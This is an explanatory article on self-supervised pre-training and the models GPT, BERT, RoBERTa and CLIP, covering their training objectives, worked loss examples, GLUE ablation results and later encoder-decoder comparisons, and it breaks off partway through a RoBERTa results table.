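# BERT, RoBERTa, GPT and CLIP: self-supervised pre-training and its spread into search and security

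## How models learn from unlabelled data, and what was tried before 2018

Self-supervised pre-training trains a model on data without task labels, using targets taken from the data itself. For example, a program removes a word from a sentence, and the model learns to predict the missing word from the rest. The trained model then serves as the starting point for a specific job, called a downstream task, such as ranking search results or detecting malicious network traffic. Four models did much to spread the method. GPT (OpenAI, 2018) and BERT (Google, 2018) learn from text. RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) is BERT with a different training procedure, and CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) learns from images and their captions.

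One reason to learn from unlabelled data is that labels are expensive. In supervised learning, a person has to attach the right answer to every training example, and for most tasks nobody has paid to label very many. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) tested its model on eight standard language tasks, with between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled training examples each. By comparison, the model was pre-trained on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia.

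### Three training tasks and one kind of loss

Raw data can supply its own training targets because its parts depend on one another. If the last word of "the ship sailed into the harbour" is hidden, the rest of the sentence still narrows the choice a great deal. A program can hide words and check the guesses billions of times.

Masked language modelling, the task behind BERT and RoBERTa, hides some of the tokens in a text. (A token is the unit a model reads, usually a word or part of a word.) The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side:

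loss = −(1/m) Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens), summed over the m hidden tokens

Next-token prediction, the task behind GPT, runs through a text from left to right and predicts each token from those before it:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the T tokens

Contrastive learning, the task behind CLIP, starts from N pairs that belong together, such as N images with their captions. The model gives every image a similarity score s with every caption and has to pick out the true partner:

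loss = −(1/N) Σ ln ( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ), summed over the N images i

All three formulas use the same penalty for a single prediction, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The pre-training loss is the average of these penalties, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

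Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty. If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the average penalty is (1.39 + 0.69)/2 = 1.04, and the perplexity is e to the power 1.04, or 2.83. A model that always chose among k equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of k, so 2.83 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens.

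With logarithms to base 2, the same penalty is measured in bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that it is then also the smallest number of bits needed to store the token for anyone who has the same model, so better prediction means better compression. Greene used an open language model with 14 billion parameters to compress news articles published after the model's release, and needed 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the standard program gzip. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is thousands of times larger than the articles. A model can compress new text this well only if it has learned regularities that hold beyond its training data, and the hope behind pre-training is that many of those regularities are also useful for other tasks.

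In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pre-training loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a common standard for AI developers. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts the average loss at roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the true token. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

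These numbers come from one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code and do not carry over to other data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores change with the dataset and with how a model splits text into tokens. A low loss also does not establish how well a model does a job. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

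The contrastive loss is easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose there are three images, of a dog, a cat and a bus, and the model has produced these scores:

| Image | Score with "a dog" | Score with "a cat" | Score with "a bus" | Probability of true caption | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

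For the dog image, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. The average penalty over the three images is 0.45, against 1.10 for a model that scores every pair alike. Most of it comes from the cat image, which matches "a dog" as well as its own caption. Training can bring that penalty down by raising the score with "a cat" from 1 to 2, which gives 0.41, or by lowering the score with "a dog" to 0, which gives 0.55. In practice it does some of both, so matching pairs move together while mismatched pairs move apart. (CLIP adds the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images.)

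### The transformer

All four models use a network design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and adds a second list that marks the token's position in the text. Layers of attention then mix information between positions. At each position, a layer computes a score for every position in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. In symbols:

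output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the embeddings, and d is the length of the lists in Q and K. Softmax turns the scores into weights, just as it produced the probabilities for the three images. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After a few layers, the embedding of "bank" in "the bank of the river" includes a good deal of information from "river".

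In an encoder such as BERT, every position can draw on context from both sides, whereas a decoder such as GPT applies a mask that sets the weight of all later positions to zero. If the scores above belong to a three-token text, a decoder drops the third score at the second token, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. Next-token prediction needs this mask because the input would otherwise contain the answer. An encoder has no such mask, so its training has to hide tokens in the text instead.

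### Putting a pre-trained model to work

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the downstream task and adjusts all the pre-trained weights. For a task with two labels, the smaller version of BERT needs only 1,536 new weights on top of its 110 million pre-trained ones. A frozen encoder keeps its pre-trained weights fixed, and only a small classifier on top learns from the labels. This takes little compute, and the same embeddings can serve many tasks, but no classifier can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Zero-shot use involves no labelled examples from the task. For instance, CLIP can sort photographs into dogs and cats by checking whether each one scores higher with the text "a dog" or "a cat".

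The claim that pre-training "improves generalisation" can mean three things. A pre-trained model may need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. It may be more accurate on new data of the same kind as its training examples, even when labels are plentiful. Or it may lose less accuracy under distribution shift, where the test data differ systematically from the training data. An example of such a shift is a spam filter trained on last year's messages and applied to this year's.

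Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An advantage with 100 labels can disappear with 100,000. A classifier that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task, can score very well on similar data and very badly on other data. Robustness is also easy to mismeasure. If a shift in the data lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 95% to 82%, the second model has lost more accuracy but is still the better one on the shifted data.

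### From digit images to language models, 2010 to early 2018

Researchers first used unsupervised pre-training to get deep networks to train properly. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues worked with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In one version of their method, the lowest layer learned to restore images with randomly blanked-out pixels. Each further layer did the same with the output of the layer below, and then the researchers trained the whole network on the labels. Pre-training reduced test error from 1.81% to 1.41% with one hidden layer and from 1.77% to 1.37% with two.

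Erhan and colleagues tested why pre-training helped. When they drew fresh random weights with the same spread as the pre-trained ones, most of the benefit disappeared (test errors of 1.94% and 1.69%), so the size of the weights was not the main reason. Among networks with equal training loss, the pre-trained ones had lower test loss, which suggests that pre-training improved generalisation, in the sense of accuracy on new data of the same kind, and not just the fit to the training data. The pre-training used the same images as the labelled training, so extra data cannot explain the result.

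Pre-training also made very small networks worse. Erhan and colleagues' explanation, which applies well beyond digits, is that learning the structure of the inputs helps only if that structure is related to the labels, and only to the extent that it is. A small network has no spare capacity for structure that is unrelated. Vision researchers later turned to pre-training on labelled data. By 2018 they rarely trained from scratch, and started instead from networks pre-trained on large labelled collections such as ImageNet, according to *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018).

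In language, word vectors were the first learned representations to be widely reused in new models. They give each word in the vocabulary an embedding. Word2vec (Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) learns these vectors by distinguishing words that belong in a context from words that do not. Word vectors fill only the first layer of a new model, so the layers above it still start from random weights. Each word also has the same vector in every sentence, even when its meaning changes. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) looked up the nearest neighbours of "play" in one popular set of vectors and found mostly words about games and sport, and none specific to the theatre.

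Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, transferred a whole network. They used an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They pre-trained it either to predict the next token or to read a document and reproduce it, then fine-tuned all of it. On IMDb film reviews, the error was 13.50% when the network was trained from scratch, 10.00% with word2vec vectors and 7.24% after pre-training to reproduce documents.

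The gain from pre-training depended on having enough relevant unlabelled text. On a small dataset of single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, pre-training on those sentences alone left the error rate at 20.3%, while adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews reduced it to 16.7%. Dai and Le took this as a sign that unlabelled text can substitute for labels. The added text was still about films, so the model was far from general-purpose.

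For ULMFiT, released in January 2018, Howard and Ruder first trained a language model on general text, 103 million words of Wikipedia. They then trained it on the task's unlabelled text, and finally on the labelled examples. To keep the last stage from wiping out what the model had learned, they unfroze the layers one at a time from the top down and made smaller adjustments to the lower layers. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. Reaching the factor of 100 reported in the abstract also required 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

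With the full training sets, the benefit of the Wikipedia stage shrank as labels grew more plentiful. The error fell from 10.67% to 5.69% on a question-sorting task with 5,500 examples (TREC-6), from 5.63% to 5.00% on IMDb with 25,000, and only from 5.52% to 5.38% on a news-sorting task with 120,000 (AG). That sits awkwardly with the digit experiments, where the advantage did not seem to fade with more labels, although the two set-ups have little in common. Howard and Ruder also compared ways of training the classifier:

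| Classifier training | IMDb error | TREC-6 error | AG error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| Last layer only | 6.49% | 16.09% | 8.38% |
| All layers, full ULMFiT method | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

Training only the last layer and freezing the rest was worse than no transfer at all on two of the three tasks. Yet ELMo, which Peters and colleagues published a month later, did very well with frozen weights. It consists of two LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and it gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. The word "play" therefore gets different vectors in a sentence about baseball and in one about Broadway.

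The difference probably lies in the model that used the language model's output. ELMo fed a full task model, which learned its own weighting of all ELMo's layers, whereas ULMFiT's frozen variant fed only a small classifier. ELMo's language model had also often trained briefly on the task's text before its weights were frozen. On one dataset of sentence pairs, this training cut its perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8.

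ELMo improved all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. The question-answering score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. In semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a model with ELMo trained on 1% of the labels did about as well as a model without it trained on 10%. These are gains in label efficiency and in accuracy on data similar to the training data. The main comparisons in all these papers drew training and test examples from the same datasets, so they don't measure robustness to distribution shift.

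ELMo still needed a separately designed model for every task. Devlin and colleagues also objected that it trains its forward and backward models separately and only joins their outputs, so no layer in either model combines the words to the left of a given word with those to its right.

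## GPT and BERT in 2018

GPT removed most of the task-specific design that ELMo still required. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pre-trained one transformer on books and then rewrote each downstream task as a sequence of tokens for the same network. Later that year, Devlin and colleagues built BERT as a two-way encoder but kept it close to GPT in most other respects. BERT did much better on the standard tests, but the two models also differed in their data and training, so it takes some care to work out how much of the improvement came from using both directions.

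### GPT, a decoder trained on books

GPT is a decoder with 12 layers. Each token's embedding has 768 numbers, and each layer runs 12 attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own Q, K and V. The model processes up to 512 tokens at a time. Its tokens come from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. After 40,000 merges, common words have their own token, while rare words are split into several.

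Radford and colleagues trained GPT on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance, because they wanted long stretches of continuous text. The corpus behind ELMo is about the same size, but its sentences are shuffled, so a model cannot learn from it how one paragraph leads to the next. GPT trained only on next-token prediction and reached a perplexity of 18.4, or an average loss of 2.91 nats per token.

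Fine-tuning adds one output layer. It takes the final embedding of the last token, which in a decoder is the only position with access to the whole text, and turns it into one score per label, and the scores go through softmax. Tasks whose input has several parts need some rearranging first:

| Task | Token sequence |
|---|---|
| Classify a text | Start marker, text, end marker |
| Decide whether one sentence implies another | Start marker, first sentence, delimiter, second sentence, end marker |
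| Judge how similar two sentences are | As above, once in each order, with the two final embeddings added together |
| Choose an answer to a question | Start marker, passage, question, delimiter, one possible answer, end marker, repeated for each answer |

In the last case, the scores of all the possible answers go through softmax together.

During fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues also kept the model predicting next tokens:

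loss = label loss + 0.5 × next-token loss

They expected the second term to improve generalisation, but it made little difference. The average score was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it, and the term tended to help only on larger datasets.

GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. For example, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% at picking the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

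### The GLUE benchmark, and GPT without pre-training

Most of the evidence on both models comes from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English tasks. The training sets range from 634 examples to about 390,000. Developers run their model on the test examples and upload its answers to a website, which averages the scores over the tasks. Wang and colleagues included small datasets because they expected a model to need knowledge from elsewhere to do well on them.

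Radford and colleagues used eight of the nine tasks for an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. They trained the same network on the labels alone, without pre-training:

| Task | Question | Labelled examples | GPT without pre-training | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 |
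| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 363,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 108,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences? | 5,700 | 30.9 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,500 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
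| RTE | Does one sentence imply another? | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Average | | | 59.9 | 74.7 |

(The scores are accuracies in per cent, except that CoLA and STS-B use correlations multiplied by 100, and QQP and MRPC use F1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that it finds.)

Pre-training helped on every task. It also mattered more than the choice of network, since replacing the transformer with a pre-trained LSTM lowered scores by only 5.6 points on average.

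Pre-training improved scores most on CoLA and STS-B and least on the two smallest datasets, MRPC and RTE, so the gain did not consistently grow as the number of labels fell. Even the pre-trained model had learned very little on these two. About 68% of MRPC's pairs have the same meaning, so a program that always answers "same" gets an F1 of about 81. Guessing on RTE gives 50%, and an earlier system had reached 61.7%.

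Like GPT's ablation, a later comparison found lower scores without pre-training. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a network with BERT large's design from random weights in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* It scored 61.5% on MNLI and 60.9% on QNLI, compared with 84.2% and 90.9% after pre-training. Its MNLI score was also far below the 75.7% that the smaller GPT network reached without pre-training. Perhaps bigger networks depend more on pre-training, or perhaps the fine-tuning settings suited pre-trained weights but not random ones.

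Radford and colleagues also tried some tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Results on these tasks improved steadily during pre-training. OpenAI pursued this idea much further with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### BERT's input and size

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. It splits text using WordPiece, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A rare word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", and the second piece is marked to show that it continues a word.

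Every input starts with a special classification token, CLS. Its final embedding serves as a summary of the whole input. If the input has two parts, such as a question and a passage, a separator token, SEP, follows each of them. Each position then enters the network as a sum:

input = token embedding + segment embedding + position embedding

The segment embedding has one value for tokens in the first part of the input and another for tokens in the second. If each embedding had only two numbers, a token embedding of (0.2, −0.5), a segment embedding of (0.1, 0.0) and a position embedding of (−0.1, 0.3) would add up to (0.2, −0.2). In BERT base, each embedding has 768 numbers, and training adjusts all three kinds.

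BERT base has 12 layers, 12 heads and 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues chose these dimensions to match GPT. BERT large has 24 layers, 16 heads, embeddings of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Most of the parameters are easy to account for. With embeddings of H numbers, attention needs four H × H matrices in each layer, and the rest of the layer needs two matrices of size H × 4H, so a layer has about 12H² weights:

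- BERT base: 30,000 × 768 + 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 108 million
- BERT large: 30,000 × 1,024 + 24 × 12 × 1,024² ≈ 333 million

Position embeddings and other small parts add a little more.

BERT's training text contained 3.3 billion words, 800 million from BooksCorpus, which GPT also used, and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia without its lists, tables and headers. Pre-training took four days for each model, using 16 of Google's TPU chips for BERT-Base and 64 for BERT-Large.

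### Why BERT hides words

An encoder cannot train on next-token prediction, because its input already contains the answers. Preventing each position from attending to its own target doesn't fix this, because information about the target can still reach it through other positions. Suppose the model has to predict "left" in "the ferry left at dawn" from the other four words. In the first layer, the position of "ferry" takes in information about "left". In the second layer, the position predicting "left" attends to "ferry" and picks up the answer.

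ELMo avoided this leak by training two separate one-way models, while BERT removes the word from the input so that no position can pass it on. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of BERT's approach, in which the mask covers everything to the right of the current position.

In BERT's version, a program picks 15% of the token positions at random. Consider this sentence, and assume that each word is one token:

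*The old ferry left the harbour at dawn and reached the island just before the storm closed the port again.*

The sentence has 20 tokens, so the program picks three of them, say "ferry", "dawn" and "storm". For each one it then makes a second random choice:

| Treatment | Chance | Example of what the model reads | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a special mask token | 80% | MASK in place of "ferry" | ferry |
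| Replace with a random token | 10% | "copper" in place of "dawn" | dawn |
| Leave unchanged | 10% | "storm" | storm |

When BERT's training program picks three words in a 20-word sentence, it masks all three about half the time. The chance that it masks one, replaces one with a random word and leaves one unchanged is about 5%. Over 100 such sentences, it picks 300 of the 2,000 positions and, on average, masks 240, replaces 30 with random words and leaves 30 unchanged.

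The loss covers only the chosen positions, and the other 17 tokens in the sentence serve as context.

The 80-10-10 rule deals with a mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning. The mask token never occurs in downstream tasks, so a model that makes predictions only at mask tokens might learn little about how to represent ordinary words. Leaving some chosen words unchanged gives it practice with those, but if the visible word were always correct, the model could just copy it. With random replacements, a visible word at a chosen position is wrong half the time, so the model has to check it against the context. The input also doesn't show which visible words will count towards the loss, which pushes the model to keep a useful representation of all of them.

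The mixed rule matters little. When Devlin and colleagues compared it with masking all the chosen tokens, fine-tuned accuracy on MNLI was 84.2% with the mixed rule and 84.3% with masks only. On a task that labels names in news text, the mixed rule raised F1 from 94.9 to 95.4 with fine-tuning and from 94.0 to 94.9 with frozen weights. A frozen encoder cannot adjust to the absence of mask tokens, which may explain why the rule helped more there. Wettig and colleagues later found that models usually did slightly worse with the mixed rule, and dropped it.

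The 15% masking rate is also a compromise. More masking gives the model more predictions to learn from but less context for each one. Wettig and colleagues found that the best rate was about 15% for a model with 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. For the largest model, going from 15% to 40% raised MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and the F1 on a question-answering dataset from 88.0 to 89.8. These gains came from a short training schedule, and with longer training the two rates performed about equally well. Even a model trained with 80% of its input masked reached 80.8% on MNLI, although its perplexity on the masked words was above 1,000.

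### Next-sentence prediction and the output layer

BERT learned a second task at the same time. Each training example contains two stretches of text. Half the time the second follows the first in the corpus, and half the time it comes from a random place in the corpus. "The man went to the store" might come before "he bought a gallon of milk" or before a sentence about penguins. The model uses the final CLS embedding to predict which case it has been given, and training adds the loss on this prediction to the masking loss.

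BERT's pre-training included next-sentence prediction because question answering and inference depend on how two texts relate, which predicting single words does not teach directly. The finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time, which suggests the task was rather easy. A random passage usually has a different topic, so the model may not need to follow the argument from one sentence to the next.

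For classification, fine-tuning adds a single matrix W, with one row for each label:

label probabilities = softmax(WC)

C is the final CLS embedding. Sentence pairs need no extra components, because attention already compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other. For tasks that label individual words, such as finding names, the new layer takes each token's final embedding as input.

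BERT handles questions about a passage by finding where the answer starts and ends. Fine-tuning learns two new lists of numbers, S for the start and E for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

where Tᵢ is the final embedding of token i and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. The end works the same way with E. Suppose the question is "When did it leave?" and the passage is "it left at dawn":

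| Token | Start score | Probability of start | End score |
|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| at | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| dawn | 3 | 0.81 | 4 |

The model adds the start and end scores for every stretch of text whose end does not come before its start. Here it picks "dawn", which scores 3 + 4 = 7, over "at dawn", which scores 1 + 4 = 5. In datasets with unanswerable questions, the CLS position stands for "no answer", and the model compares its score with the others.

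Devlin and colleagues tested this on SQuAD, a dataset of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. They measured F1, which reflects the overlap in words with the correct answer. A single BERT large model, first fine-tuned on another question-answering dataset, scored 91.8, compared with 91.2 for humans. On a later version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, BERT scored 83.1, which was 5.1 points above the best earlier system but below the human score of 89.5.

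BERT also worked well with frozen weights. In named entity recognition, BERT base scored 96.4 with fine-tuning and 96.1 when its top four layers supplied fixed embeddings to a two-layer LSTM. This fits the earlier contrast between ELMo and ULMFiT, where frozen weights did well if they fed a substantial task model.

### Results on GLUE

Devlin and colleagues reported these test scores. They left out GLUE's ninth task, WNLI, because every system submitted by then had done worse on it than always giving the most common answer would.

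| Task | GPT | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| MNLI, other genres | 81.4 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

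BERT base improved on GPT most where labels were scarce. It gained 5.8 to 10.4 points on the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 labeled examples, and 0.9 to 3.1 points on the four larger ones. On RTE and MRPC, where GPT had barely beaten guessing, BERT base clearly beat it.

These accuracy gains were measured on data much like the training data. The second MNLI row is the table's closest equivalent to a test under distribution shift, and the shift is mild. BERT base scored 1.2 points lower on the unfamiliar genres than on the familiar ones, and GPT scored 0.7 points lower, so BERT was more accurate on both sets but no less sensitive to the change in genre.

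Model size helped as well. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT at several sizes with the same data and procedure. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9% with 3 layers to 84.4% with 12 and 86.6% with 24 wider layers. On MRPC it rose from 79.8% to 86.7% and then 87.8%. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the largest model, with 340 million parameters, does not overfit MRPC's 3,500 examples because fine-tuning starts from good weights and adds very few new ones. They also say that size helps most on tasks with little training data, but the GLUE table supports this only in part. Among the small tasks, BERT large gained 8.4 points over BERT base on CoLA and 3.7 on RTE, but less than one point on STS-B and MRPC.

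### How much of the gain comes from using both directions?

Comparing BERT base with GPT cannot answer this, because the networks are about the same size but their training differed in several ways. BERT was trained on four times as much text, and each training step covered 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for GPT. BERT still made fewer predictions per step, about 19,000, because it predicts only 15% of the tokens. It learned its CLS and SEP tokens during pre-training, whereas GPT learned its delimiters only in fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues also picked the best learning rate for each task, while GPT used one setting throughout. They note that small datasets are much more sensitive to such settings, so some of BERT's advantage on them may come from tuning.

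Their ablation is better evidence. They trained more versions of BERT base on the same data, first without next-sentence prediction and then as a one-way model with next-token prediction:

| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| One-way, without next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
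| One-way, with a two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Removing next-sentence prediction from BERT lowered its score by 3.5 points on QNLI and by 0.6 or less on the other tasks. A year later, RoBERTa showed that BERT could do without it. Switching from two-way to one-way context lowered scores by 9.0 points on MRPC and 10.1 on SQuAD, but by only 1.8 on MNLI and about half a point on QNLI and SST-2.

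The one-way model did worse on SQuAD because its embedding of a token contains nothing about the words after it, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer begins there. An LSTM that reads the embeddings in both directions can supply that context. It started from random weights at fine-tuning and still recovered 7.1 points of the 10.1-point gap. So most of the gap came from how the task used the model's output, and about 3 points came from the pre-training.

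The one-way version scored 82.1% on the MNLI development set, the same as GPT on the test set. The comparison is reasonable because BERT base scored 84.4% on the development set and 84.6% on the test set. The matching scores suggest that Wikipedia and the larger training steps contributed little on this task, and that reading in both directions explains most of BERT's lead.

The ablation still changes two things at once, because the one-way version has both a different attention pattern and a different training task. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, separated the two. They trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on the same text and fine-tuned them on six GLUE tasks. The table gives average accuracy:

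| Parameters | Next-token, one-way attention | Masked, one-way attention | Masked, two-way attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 83.6 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| 355 million | 85.8 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 87.2 | not trained | 89.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 88.7 | not trained | 90.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 88.6 | not trained | 91.0 |

Masking brought no benefit with one-way attention, so the gain depends on using context from both sides of a word. The gain did not shrink as the models grew. On MNLI, the two-way model with 125 million parameters beat the one-way model by 1.7 points, close to the 1.8-point gap in BERT's ablation.

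On the small datasets, however, the two-way model with 125 million parameters led by only 2.7 points on MRPC, instead of 9.0, and trailed the one-way model on RTE, with 68.6% against 70.4%. That one-way model is about the same size and design as GPT, which scored 56.0% on RTE. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Artetxe and colleagues report the best of twelve fine-tuning settings on the development set. But they make it hard to attribute BERT's ten-point lead on RTE to two-way reading, since more varied training text and better fine-tuning could account for all of it.

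*Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) tests a less compute-intensive alternative to full two-way attention, in which one BERT-style network learns to predict both the next token and the previous one but never attends to both sides at once. On average, it scored higher on GLUE than a forward-only model but lower than one trained with masking. This result supports the objection that Devlin and colleagues had raised against ELMo's separate models.

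### Encoders and decoders since 2025

Decoders have since become far larger than encoders, and many developers now adapt them to tasks that BERT was once used for. BERT remains in wide use, with 90 million downloads of BERT base in March 2025 alone, according to Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens, with the same procedure. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on MNLI, one point higher than a decoder with 400 million. The decoders were better at generating text.

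Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, found a larger gap after training 38 models on up to 100 billion tokens each. Models with 610 million parameters averaged 87.0 on sentence classification after masked training and 83.6 after next-token training. On question answering, the scores were 62.8 and 42.1. These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of the pre-training method, because all the models were fine-tuned with two-way attention, even those pre-trained with one-way attention. Artetxe and colleagues had found that switching a small one-way model to two-way attention for fine-tuning cut its average accuracy from 83.6% to 75.9%.

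One advantage of next-token prediction for encoders is that every token provides a target. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the next-token model scored 66.8% on MNLI after 5,000 training steps, compared with 56.9% for the masked model, but it was behind by step 10,000. With a fixed training budget, starting with next-token prediction and finishing with masking worked best. Spending the first quarter of the steps on next-token prediction reliably beat masking alone.

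The two teams disagree about converting a finished decoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results by training a next-token model further with masking than by giving a masked model the same extra training. Weller and colleagues gave their decoders 50 billion tokens of masked training, but a converted decoder with 1 billion parameters still scored lower on MNLI than an encoder with 400 million. They suspect that the other team's result reflects its smaller amount of training data, since models learn faster early on with next-token prediction. That explanation fits the learning curves, but neither team tested it directly.

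A brief return to next-token prediction can also help an encoder that has already finished its training. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to biomedical text by switching to next-token prediction for a while and then back to masking. The resulting model scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on French tasks and 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on English ones than a model trained with masking throughout on the same data and compute. The benefit disappeared when they froze the lower layers during the next-token phase, so the extra targets seem to help by changing those layers. The finished encoder still uses two-way attention.

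## RoBERTa in 2019 and which training choices matter

BERT's pre-training involved many choices about masking, batch size, text and training time, and Devlin and colleagues had tested only a few of them. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) examined the rest while keeping BERT's network and masked language modelling. Their best model beat BERT by a wide margin, which cast doubt on claims that newer methods had improved on BERT by changing the training task.

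### One change at a time

The first experiments used a network the size of BERT base and BERT's original text, 16GB from BooksCorpus and Wikipedia.

BERT's training program chose which words to hide before training began. It made ten copies of the text, each with different words masked, and training made 40 passes over the text, so each masked copy was used four times. Liu and colleagues instead drew a new mask each time a sequence was used. F1 on SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, rose from 78.3 to 78.7, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3% to 84.0%. The change made little difference to these scores, but they kept it because longer training would otherwise repeat each mask more often.

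The RoBERTa paper also compared four ways of filling the 512-token input, two of them without next-sentence prediction. The tests included RACE, a set of school-exam questions on which Radford and colleagues had tested GPT.

| Input | Next-sentence prediction | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stretches of text, as in BERT | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
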